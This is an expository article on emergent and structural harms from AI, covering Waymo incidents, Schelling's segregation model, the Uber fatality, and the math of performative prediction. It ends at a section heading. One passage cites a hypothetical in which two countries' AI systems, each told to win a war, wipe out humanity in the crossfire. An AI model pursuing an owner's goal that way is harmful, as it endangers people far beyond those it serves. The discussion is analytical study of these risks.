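# Emergent harms of AI systems in complex social settings and their implications for governance

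## What an emergent harm is

Researchers use the term "emergent harms" for harms that no designer intended and no user chose, but that arise when AI systems, people, firms and institutions react to one another. These harms range from a nuisance on one street to damage across a market, and it is easier to see how they work in the smaller cases.

In the summer of 2024, driverless cars that the robotaxi company Waymo parked overnight in a lot in San Francisco's South of Market district began honking at one another, sometimes at four in the morning. One neighbour complained of more broken nights in two weeks than in the previous twenty years, according to ABC7 Chicago's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024). Waymo had recently added a safety feature that sounded the horn when another car reversed too close, as a careful human driver would.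 A spokesperson told Business Insider that the feature had been "working great in the city" but that the company had not expected it to go off so often in its own lots. Waymo's cars were reversing towards each other there, which set off what heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes as chain reactions, and the company changed the software.

Every car in that lot correctly followed a sensible rule, and a tester who tried one in city traffic would have passed it. An emergent harm, like the one in the lot, comes from interaction among several systems, people or institutions. Nobody intends it, and testing each part alone would not reveal it. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, applies the idea to discrimination, exclusion and market distortion, which can result from how models, data practices, institutional incentives and users combine, even if none of these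 is a problem in isolation. AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions over many steps on someone's behalf, can also cause emergent harms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents which each pass their own safety tests may still fail as a group, and that such failures often take time to build up, so tests made of single questions and answers will generally miss them.

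More familiar kinds of harm can be traced to a culprit or a broken part. In harm by design, somebody wants the harmful result or accepts it as a side effect. A firm that builds software to reject applicants from one neighbourhood, for example, intends to exclude them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In a malfunction, a part fails to do its job. The paper gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The paper classes a harm as a structural risk if changing one person's behaviour or one system's controls would not have prevented it. The honking was emergent but not structural, since a single software update ended it.

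These categories overlap, as Shah and colleagues say of their own. A group of interacting AI models may become unstable with no attacker present, and an attacker may then exploit the same weakness, which is why *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) places the two cases on a continuum. "Emergent" also differs from "systemic", which describes how much of a society or market a harm could reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies effects on the labour market and on human autonomy as systemic risks. The honking was emergent but not systemic, because it reached only a few apartment buildings.

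### Complex systems and Schelling's checkerboard

The theory behind the term predates AI governance. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) gave a rough definition of a complex system as one made up of many parts that interact in a way that is not simple. Even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction, he wrote, "it is not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole". For example, someone could know how every car in a city brakes and how every driver behaves, and still be unable to predict where traffic will jam at six o'clock. A piano also has thousands of parts, but it is complicated rather than complex, because a technician can study its parts separately and predict what the assembled instrument will do.

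*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) treats AI systems in use as sociotechnical systems, in which a technology acts through people, organisations and rules. A model's output influences people's decisions, which in turn change the data and incentives under which the model operates. Studying the model alone leaves out those decisions and their effects.

A pattern is emergent when it appears in the whole but none of the parts has it or aims at it. The standard example comes from *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, in which the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) placed 138 counters of two kinds at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving 70 squares empty. Each counter stands for a resident, whose neighbours are whoever occupies the eight surrounding squares. Residents want at least half of their neighbours to be of their own kind. A resident with fewer than half moves to the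 nearest vacant square that meets the demand, and the moves continue until everyone is content.

At the start the two groups were thoroughly mixed. Neighbours of the same kind made up 53% of the total for one group and 46% for the other, and 43 residents were discontented. When the moving stopped, these shares had risen to about five-sixths and four-fifths. Residents wanted only half their neighbours to be of their own kind, and an alternating pattern would have given everyone exactly that. The moves led to sorting instead because each departure left the mover's old neighbours with one fewer of their own kind, which could push them out too, and each arrival made the new place more attractive to others of that kind. Changing the order of moves alters the map considerably but has little effect on the degree of sorting. Schelling told readers they could check this in ten minutes with a roll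 of pennies and a roll of nickels. In later versions of the model, sorting begins fairly abruptly once residents demand that more than about a third of their neighbours be of their own kind.

Schelling's model shows how segregation could arise, but it cannot establish how segregation actually arose. Schelling left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and conceded that his own mechanism might matter less than either. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of reading notes, calls the model "extremely beautiful" but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation in America began. Even if that is right, Schelling's warning that one usually cannot infer people's motives from the pattern they jointly produce still holds. When AI is involved, a discriminatory pattern in who gets loans therefore does not prove that a bank wanted it, though the mere possibility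 of an innocent mechanism does not prove that the bank didn't.

### Feedback, nonlinearity, coupling and cascade

Schelling's residents move in response to other residents' moves, and their own moves prompt others to respond. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's output affects its later input. A familiar example is a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker, which picks up the amplified sound and sends it back to be amplified again, until the speaker howls. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. The predictions influence what buyers and sellers do, and the resulting prices are used in the next round of predictions. Researchers call this effect performative prediction.

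Nonlinearity means that effects are out of proportion to causes. A shop till that can serve sixty customers an hour keeps waits tolerable when fifty arrive. If arrivals rise by 40%, to seventy an hour, the queue grows by ten people every hour, and waits keep getting longer for as long as customers arrive at that rate.

Coupling is the degree to which a disturbance in one part of a system carries over to the others. It is tight when no slack or barrier separates the parts. Simon's parable of two watchmakers illustrates the disadvantage of tight coupling. Hora and Tempus both made watches of about 1,000 parts, and both had to stop work whenever the phone rang. Each time Tempus stopped, his unfinished watch fell apart. Hora built stable units of ten parts, joined ten of those into a larger unit and so on, so he lost only a few minutes' work to each call. If the chance of an interruption is one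 in a hundred for each part added, Tempus completes a watch with probability 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 44 times in a million attempts, whereas Hora completes a ten-part unit with probability 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about nine times in ten. Simon roughly estimated that Tempus needed about four thousand times as long per watch. He was writing about biological evolution, but engineers use the same approach when they put barriers between the parts of a network.

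A cascade is a failure that spreads through the connections between a system's parts. Kolt and colleagues describe power cuts that knock out the internet, which causes further power cuts. They see a similar risk wherever many products are built on one AI model, since a defect in the model can appear in all of them. When decision-makers rely on the same model, their errors also coincide, a condition researchers call algorithmic monoculture.

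All of this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to roughly 30% of the city and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote human assistant to confirm that they may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests came so close together that a backlog formed. Just over 800 cars entered the affected area, and Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in all, according to a report in The Voice of San Francisco on a later City Hall hearing. The arrangement held up for the first hours, but by evening requests were arriving faster than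 the assistants could answer them, and cars sat waiting at intersections.

The stationary cars then got in the way of everyone else. SFCTA, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, reports that they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. One of these was the substation fire that had put the lights out in the first place, so the cascade had run back to its own source. (SFCTA also speaks of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The Voice's account of Waymo's data, 1,593 stoppages among some 800 cars, suggests that it counted stops and not vehicles.)

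Whether to call this an emergent harm depends on what one takes the parts to be. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and that the trouble was an "operational management failure". It is accurate to say that the individual cars were sound but interacted badly, and also that one component of the company, its remote assistance, was too small for the job. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. This is a reason to prefer looking at the whole company, because such a jam is hard to clear for an operator who manages each car as though it were alone on the road.

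### Two meanings of emergence

In machine learning, "emergence" usually refers instead to abilities that appear in a model as its developers make it larger. Kolt and colleagues cite GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. It was built much like its predecessors, but its greater size gave it a new ability to learn a task from a few examples. They compare such jumps to water freezing at a certain temperature.

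An ability of this kind belongs to one model, so a tester who has only that model can in principle find it. Emergent harms, the sole subject of the sections that follow, arise from interactions between systems and the people and institutions around them. A new ability can contribute to such a harm, since it may change what people delegate to a machine, but emergent harms can also occur without any new ability, as with the horns in the parking lot.

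### Caused, and often foreseeable

An emergent harm still has causes that people can study, though the word "emergent" can suggest otherwise. Simon wrote that the whole exceeds the sum of its parts "not in an ultimate, metaphysical sense" but in a practical one, because working out the consequences is hard. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) seems to go further, defining emergent behaviour as something one cannot deduce or explain from the behaviour of the single components. But its definition also locates the origin of that behaviour in the components' interaction, which people can study. Paz writes that "Complexity does not negate causality; it complicates it," and recommends asking how several factors worked together over time instead of looking for the one model that caused the damage.

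Whether emergent harms can be predicted is more contested. Kolt and colleagues hold that complex systems are inherently unpredictable, which is fair when applied to details, since no one could have named in advance the intersections where Waymo's cars would stall. But the type of failure may be predictable. Smith calls the road conditions that night "unusual – but still foreseeable", and he and Matt Wansley had already urged developers and regulators to plan for overwhelmed remote assistants and for roads obstructed by automated vehicles. Schelling's model was also partly predictable. He knew before he moved a counter that any stable arrangement must meet every resident's minimum demand, but he played it out to learn how far the sorting would exceed that minimum.

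*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that handing actions over to AI should not erase human or institutional responsibility. That a harm was emergent is a poor excuse for a company or regulator that was warned about it and could have acted.

### What each kind of study can contribute

Researchers study emergent harms with very different methods, which the blackout can illustrate. They can argue that approving cars one at a time ignores the assistants those cars share. With a mathematical model, they can calculate the rate of requests at which seventy assistants fall behind. A simulation can add streets, and cars that block other cars. Basir recommends agent-based models for studying varied individual behaviour, and more aggregate models for feedback loops across a whole population. In an agent-based model, many actors follow local rules while the researcher watches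 the overall pattern. Paz values simulation for exposing unintended consequences and adaptive responses, but warns against treating it as prediction. Before the first car is on the road, engineers can also use hazard analysis, a procedure from safety engineering. They start from a dangerous state, such as a fire engine stuck behind an empty taxi, and look for the ways a system could get there.

Observation is needed to establish whether the harm occurs outside the model. Experiments with people or groups of AI agents can isolate a cause if they include enough of the system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends testing all the agents together over many rounds, in the configuration they will have in use, and notes that this is harder than testing each agent alone. Field studies observe systems under real conditions, but this makes causes harder to separate. An investigation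 of one event can recover the order in which things went wrong, as the San Francisco hearing partly did, but it cannot establish how often similar events will occur. Estimates of frequency can come from incident databases, which contain only what somebody noticed and reported, or from surveys of experts, whose judgement may be the only evidence available when a harm is too slow or too new to have left a record.

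## The argument that rules for developers and operators miss some harms

Most rules about AI govern what one party does. A developer must test a model before releasing it, an operator must supervise it, and a user must not commit fraud with it. Some researchers argue that certain harms would still occur even if everyone obeyed such rules.

Much of their work builds on *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short essay by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). The essay objects to dividing risks from AI into misuse and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, where a system failed or a person abused it. The usual remedies, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits, also apply at that step. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the chain is often much longer, with more points at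 which to intervene.

They illustrate this with the railways of 1914. On one prominent but disputed account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis in which many decisions were defensive into a general war. The trains ran as their designers intended, and nobody misused them.

One way to recognise such cases is to ask whether the risk would fall if a single actor behaved differently, for example if an engineer were more careful or a user better behaved. If the risk would stay about the same, the cause lies in what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structure, the environment and incentives under which everyone acts. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

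With what later writers have added, the argument runs like this:

1. Rules for developers and operators govern one system, or the conduct of one person or firm, at a time.
2. Some harms depend on how systems, people and firms react to one another, and on the incentives they share.
3. Every part can therefore meet its own requirements while the whole still does harm.
4. People and firms also adapt to requirements, and in doing so may move a harm to a place where no requirement applies.
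5. So rules for developers and operators leave some harms in place even when everyone complies.

The single-actor test leaves a gap because it covers only one party changing alone, while a law changes many parties at once. If every carmaker cuts corners because its rivals do, no carmaker can solve the problem by itself, but an ordinary safety rule that binds them all might. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can alter incentives for everyone, and they write that the main obstacle is regulators' lack of resources and competence. Between countries, no authority can do the same. They cite the defence official Bob Work, who expected the United States to build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from machine speed. Shared incentives are therefore not enough to show that rules for developers and operators miss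 some harms, at least for domestic law. The argument also needs the claim that the parts of a system can all comply with the rules and still cause harm together.

### Two directions of influence

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish AI's effect on structure from structure's effect on AI. Their main example of AI affecting structure is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track its rival's missiles and submarines, the rival might fear losing them and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were defensive. The resulting war need not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say the plausibility of this scenario "remains to be seen". Their more everyday examples include markets becoming monopolies because AI favours large firms, and privacy eroding because AI makes personal data easier to collect and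 sell.

In the other direction, existing incentives influence how people build and use AI. Kolt and colleagues apply this to tail risks, which are rare but very large harms. These harms can start with a defect in one system and spread outwards, but they may also arise because economic incentives and corporate governance lead firms to use AI in high-stakes work without sufficient safeguards. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) includes harmful feedback loops among the structural causes that precede accidents and misuse. For instance, AI can change people's incentives, which then affect what AI they build next.

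### The Uber crash

In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's software, with a safety driver behind the wheel.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to show how incentives can lead to what looks like a technical accident. Commentators first blamed the car's vision, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that, if it was oversensitive, the car would look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

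The official investigation supports part of this account. Fortune (2018) reported the preliminary finding that the software classed Herzberg first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that emergency braking was necessary. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own braking system to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior" and relied on the safety driver to step in, but had not designed its system to alert her. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) describes the final findings. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not identify her as a pedestrian, so the commentators who suspected a problem with the car's vision were partly right.

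The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, since she had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It faulted Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight. The NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

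As a single event, the crash fails the single-actor test, because Herzberg would probably have lived if the driver had watched the road or if Uber had left the Volvo's brake on. The general risk of such crashes, which interests Zwetsloot and Dafoe, may pass the test, because a more cautious engineer in the same job would have faced the same pressure to impress. But most of the failings on the NTSB's list were one company's, and rules for operators can apply to a company. The crash is good evidence that incentives affect safety, but much weaker evidence that rules for developers and operators cannot change those incentives.

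### Many hands and moral crumple zones

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands", as NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* recounts. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits her argument in light of machine learning and lists her three other barriers to accountability: developers dismiss bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

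One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly entered a certain wrong series of commands, the machine released radiation while its display indicated that it had not, so the technician would deliver another dose. Everyone from the programmers to the company's executives had some part in the accidents, which obscured the responsibility of the people whose part mattered most.

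The problem of many hands is about who should answer for a harm, while the single-actor test is about who could have prevented it. A harm can raise the problem of many hands without being structural. For example, many people helped make the Therac-25 dangerous, but its manufacturer could have made it safe.

When many people contribute to a failure, responsibility sometimes falls on the person who happened to be nearest instead of disappearing among them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision. The human operator takes the blame for a failure they had only limited control over, and this protects the reputation of the technology. Elish sees the Uber driver as a likely case. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges, and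 a year later prosecutors found that Uber was not criminally liable. Elish questions whether Uber should have given anyone the driver's job at all, since decades of research show that people become less alert when monitoring automation and are bad at taking over from it suddenly.

Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, bears more directly on whether a system made of safe parts is itself safe. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But the angle had become so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading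 became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action set off the alarm.

Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Certifiers approve it as a piece of software, and Elish points out that no certificate covers its interaction with the crew, which is the kind of gap the argument predicts. But the aircraft also had faulty sensors, which froze. Airbus already knew of the problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes. Elish also notes that highly automated systems have made flying significantly safer overall.

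### Rules that displace a harm

Paz argues that regulation can itself contribute to emergent harms. He criticises risk-based regulation, in which a regulator sorts AI systems into categories such as high and low risk and imposes stricter duties on the riskier ones. This works best if the regulator can list the harms in advance and firms do not reorganise themselves around the categories. Paz expects firms to reorganise in this way, and regards it as a rational response to the rules.

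He imagines a regulator that tries to prevent discrimination by requiring bias audits for any high-risk system used in hiring. Firms respond by replacing a single decision-making system with several smaller ones that filter, recommend and review, none of which counts as high-risk by itself. Auditors examine the components separately, and the human reviewers see only the candidates who passed the earlier stages. Every document is in order, but the discrimination continues and is harder to detect. Small firms that cannot afford such arrangements leave the market, which strengthens the large ones.

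This could happen without anyone hiding anything. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) reports that audits of hiring tools concentrate on the four-fifths rule, under which the selection rate for a protected group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose that an employer uses three filters in a row, and each lets women through at 90% of the rate for men. Each filter comfortably passes the rule, but the whole process fails it, because women get through at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%, of the rate for men.

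Paz presents his scenario as an illustration. He says it reflects a pattern that observers have seen repeatedly, but he names no case. The problem also has a fairly simple remedy that is still a rule for operators, since the regulator could require the employer to audit the whole process from application to job offer. The scenario is therefore a good argument against auditing components separately, but it does not show that rules for operators must fail. Paz would presumably answer that firms will adapt to the new rule too, for instance by moving some of the filtering to a recruitment agency. Only observation can show whether they do so faster than regulators can respond.

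According to Complexity Science Hub's *Experts Urge Complex Systems Approach to Assess AI Risks*, a 2024 paper by Dániel Kondor and colleagues makes the related criticism that existing risk assessment frameworks concentrate on immediate and specific harms. Co-author Fariba Karimi says that long-term risks are not a linear combination of short-term ones, so assessors cannot find them by adding up the short-term risks.

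Their case study is the algorithm that graded British pupils during the Covid-19 pandemic. About 40% of students received lower marks than they could reasonably have expected, and those from disadvantaged communities suffered most. The algorithm's designers had worried about grade inflation, while teachers' responses to a consultation show that they were more concerned about the lasting effect of an undeserved low grade. This is a good reason to consult a wider range of people before using an algorithm. But this was a single algorithm, and its operators could have changed it or declined to use it, so the case offers little support for the claim that nobody in particular could have prevented the harm.

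### Whether every harm is structural

If every incentive to be careless counts as structure, it is hard to think of a harm that isn't structural. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher Krueger (2023) classes the large majority of existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival, as structural. He compares it to climate change and writes that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. That description would also fit many ordinary industrial accidents.

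*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Krueger recommends, largely concedes the point. It treats structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than as a separate category. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other measures.

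This makes the concept more defensible but weakens the argument that relies on it. If structural harms are not a distinct kind of harm, rules can only neglect some causes of harms they already cover, rather than miss structural harms as a group. Still, the older categories do seem to leave out some cases. In the discussion below Krueger's post, Steven Byrnes imagined two countries that each tell an advanced AI to win a war, with humanity wiped out in the crossfire. Both systems tried to do what their owners asked, and neither country wanted this result. Byrnes, who otherwise defends the word "accident", agreed that neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes this case well.

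### Emergence as an excuse

A company whose product has hurt people may find it convenient to call the harm emergent. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety paper, raised a similar worry about the word "structural" in reply to Krueger. He thought it suggested that no specific person or organisation was at fault, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger thought this was a good point but still considered "structural" the better description in many cases, because talk of carelessness leads people to think that developers need only be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less cautious.

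Raji and colleagues offer some evidence for this worry. They examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which AI or a similar technology had failed and caused harm, and often traced the failure to particular choices by developers. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud falsely flagged more than 20,000 claims. In Idaho, the team that built a formula for disability assistance had to discard two-thirds of its records because of errors, and used the rest anyway. Raji and colleagues list the Uber crash under missing safety features. They also have a category for unanticipated interactions, but even there they hold designers partly responsible. For example, when police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches, the designers could have built in warnings or error messages.

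These cases are a reason not to be fatalistic, but they cannot show that emergent harms are rare. Raji and colleagues chose cases in which the technology itself had failed and excluded failures of the surrounding infrastructure or environment, where most emergent harms would occur.

An emergent cause also does not rule out fault. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five grades that lawyers distinguish: intending a harm, knowing that it will follow as a side effect, knowing that it might, failing to know what one should have known, and being unable to know. One can apply this scale to each contributor separately. The first time parked robotaxis kept a street's residents awake, their operator could plausibly claim one of the milder grades, but it could not do so the second time. The NTSB took a similar approach to the Uber crash when it criticised the driver,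 the company and the state without treating the failings of one as an excuse for the others.

### Leaving it to developers

Advanced AI has few developers and many users, and a developer can often prevent a harm more cheaply than anyone else. Lawyers call a party in this position the cheapest cost avoider and generally see a case for making it responsible. The warning by Kolt and colleagues about defects in a shared model supports this view. One repair to the model can benefit every product built on it, while a regulator who started with the users would have to find each of them. Waymo, for example, needed only one software update to quieten its parking lot.

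Google DeepMind, one of those few developers, nevertheless left structural risks out of its 2025 plan for the safety of advanced AI. Shah and colleagues explain that structural risks are a much bigger category than the others they consider, and that each often needs its own approach. They also think these risks are much harder for a developer to address, because addressing them often takes new norms or institutions. Even what counts as a solution may be a political question. Their examples of structural risks include people gradually handing over political and economic responsibilities to AI, and everyone consulting the same AI assistant about moral decisions. They do expect technical work to help indirectly, since better methods of training models to follow a given standard would make it easier for governments to impose one.

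Dafoe co-wrote the paper, so the exclusion hardly reflects ignorance of the argument. But a developer has an interest in describing a large class of harms as someone else's responsibility. The paper also describes structural risks as slow enough that people in principle have plenty of time to counteract them. That description fits a gradual loss of human control better than the San Francisco blackout, when a backlog of requests led to a traffic jam in a single evening.

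The paper's main reason is sound. A company that sells a filter for job applications does not know which two other filters an employer will add, and it cannot test a combination that does not yet exist. Making developers responsible is a sensible way to deal with defects in a shared model, but it helps much less when the harm depends on what other people later connect to that model.

### Acting on what nobody can predict

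Kolt and colleagues write that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what side effects they will have. A regulator might agree and still not know what to require of firms, because a rule that only tells them to expect surprises doesn't tell them what to do. Unpredictability can also support opposite policies, since one person will conclude that the government should ban a system and another that it should wait and see.

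A mountain rescue service can measure the slope and the snow and close a piste without knowing which skier would set off an avalanche. Paz wants AI regulators to take a similar approach by mapping which actors are involved, how they divide decisions, where their incentives conflict and which feedback loops amplify harm. Regulators could then use causal analysis to compare interventions without predicting individual events. Kolt and colleagues add that waiting for certainty has its own risks. Border closures in a pandemic work best early on, when officials know least, and may achieve little by the time the evidence is complete.

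Both comparisons make the case for acting on AI look stronger than it is. People who study snow or epidemics have long records of earlier disasters and have learned from them which signs matter. Regulators of AI have a much shorter record. They cannot tell from a map of feedback loops which loop is dangerous unless somebody has measured how strong the loops are, and intervening early against a harmless one would impose a burden without preventing any harm.

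### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

The argument therefore depends on the factual claim that making each part safe does not make the whole safe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) assumes this when it states that systemic risks, meaning emergent effects of integrating AI into other systems, "don't require any single AI system to behave badly". The example of the three hiring filters proves by multiplication that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, at least if passing the audit counts as being safe. It does not prove that this happens in practice, or often enough to justify a different kind of rule.

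The real cases fit the argument less clearly than the filter example does. Uber's car failed to recognise a pedestrian and had its emergency brake turned off, and the speed sensors on Flight 447 froze. In both cases, investigators could identify a part that had failed. Waymo's honking cars fit the argument better, but the only harm they caused was waking the neighbours.

A serious harm would be more convincing evidence if every part had met a reasonable standard beforehand and the harm stopped when somebody changed only the connections between the parts. A defender of existing rules could still argue, sometimes correctly, that a stricter standard for some part would have prevented the harm. But if a stricter standard for one filter has to specify what the other two filters may do, it is no longer a rule about a single part.

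## Mathematical models of feedback and shared errors

The three hiring filters in the previous section are a small mathematical model. Like more elaborate models, it proves that a mechanism can produce a harm if certain assumptions hold, and anyone can check the steps. Finding out how often those assumptions hold in real banks, police forces or markets requires measurement.

### Predictions that change what they predict

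A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) starts from this example and develops a general theory of predictions that influence their own outcomes. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. The paper replaces that distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when the bank acts on the predictions of a model with parameters θ.

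Institutions usually cope with changing data by retraining. They collect the outcomes that occurred under the current model, fit a new model to them, put it to use and repeat. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a penalty for the error that model θ makes on case z. Retraining replaces the current model θ<sub>t</sub> with

θ<sub>t+1</sub> = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ<sub>t</sub>).

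A model θ is performatively stable if retraining on data from D(θ) returns θ, so that no other model fits those data better. It is performatively optimal if no other model θ′ would have a lower loss on the data it would bring about, D(θ′), than θ has on data from D(θ). A bank may find a stable model simply by retraining, but to find an optimal one it has to learn how people would react to models it has never used.

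Suppose that 10 out of every 100 borrowers would default if the bank predicted no defaults, and that each predicted default raises interest rates enough to cause another 0.5 defaults on average. The average number of defaults is then 10 + 0.5 × the number predicted. If the bank starts by predicting 0, it observes 10 defaults, so its retrained model predicts 10. That prediction leads to 15 defaults, and the next two rounds lead to 17.5 and 18.75. A prediction of 20 is stable because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, and each round halves the remaining gap to 20.

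An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes at that point would find no bias, even though the forecast has doubled the number of defaults. The auditor cannot detect this from the comparison because it does not show what would have happened under a different forecast.

With a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 0.5, the predictions are 0, 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 and then exceed 100, the total number of borrowers. In reality the process would stop when everyone had defaulted. With a coefficient of exactly 1, the prediction rises by 10 every round, so there is no stable point. The coefficient can also be negative, as when a warning leads people to avoid the danger. At −0.5, the predictions alternate above and below 6.67 as they converge on it.

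Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly people react to the model. If two models differ by some distance, the data they lead to differ by at most ε times that distance. The other two numbers describe the loss. A large γ means that the loss curves steeply around its minimum, so the data clearly favor one model. The number β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Retraining therefore settles if people react weakly to one model compared with how firmly the data determine the next. For squared error and a single predicted number, γ equals β, so the condition is that the coefficient lies between −1 and 1.

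Without the condition, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 0 when the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise, much as a forecast of crowds might keep people away from a beach. The retrained forecasts then alternate between 1 and 0. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that algorithms that learn from data as it arrives can reach stability even when the loss lacks the steep curvature that the 2020 theorem requires.

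### Stable does not mean harmless

In the loan example, the stable prediction is also the optimal one, provided the scatter of outcomes around their mean stays the same. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 75%, which equals the resulting chance of heads. But a forecast of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error, even though the chance of heads is then only about 77%, because the higher forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

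An institution that accounted for its own influence and cared only about accuracy would therefore have a reason to make people more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when this influence is weak, so the incentive matters mostly where predictions have strong effects.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies strong effects, using the same kind of equation as the loan example. An engineer can stabilise a loop with a coefficient above 1 through regularisation, which here means adding a penalty for large predictions. Suppose the penalty halves every prediction the model would otherwise make. With a coefficient of 1.5, successive predictions are then 0, 5, 8.75 and so on, approaching 20. The loop settles, but a prediction of 20 leads to 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40 defaults, so the forecast is half the true number.

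This matters less if the institution needs only a ranking. Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to those with the longest predicted times. If watching time depends partly on a video's quality, penalised retraining converges to predictions proportional to quality, even when the platform's influence on watching time is much stronger than that of quality. Hardt applies the idea to language models trained partly on the output of earlier models, a practice that Kolt and colleagues feared would compound errors. Real data can serve as the stable signal, as quality does for videos, and keep the process from diverging.

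Hardt also shows how an institution could measure the strength of the feedback. In the loan example, successive predictions change by 10, 5 and 2.5. Dividing each change by the one before gives the coefficient, 0.5. Two rounds of retraining are enough to find it if people's reactions stay the same. If a recession begins between the rounds, the ratio combines the recession's effect with the bank's.

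An institution may also misjudge the feedback loop because the people it observes are unrepresentative. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an app whose existing users react to its predictions differently from the wider public. In the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true while the population as a whole does the opposite, so the app's data greatly overstate its accuracy for the population.

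### The policing urn

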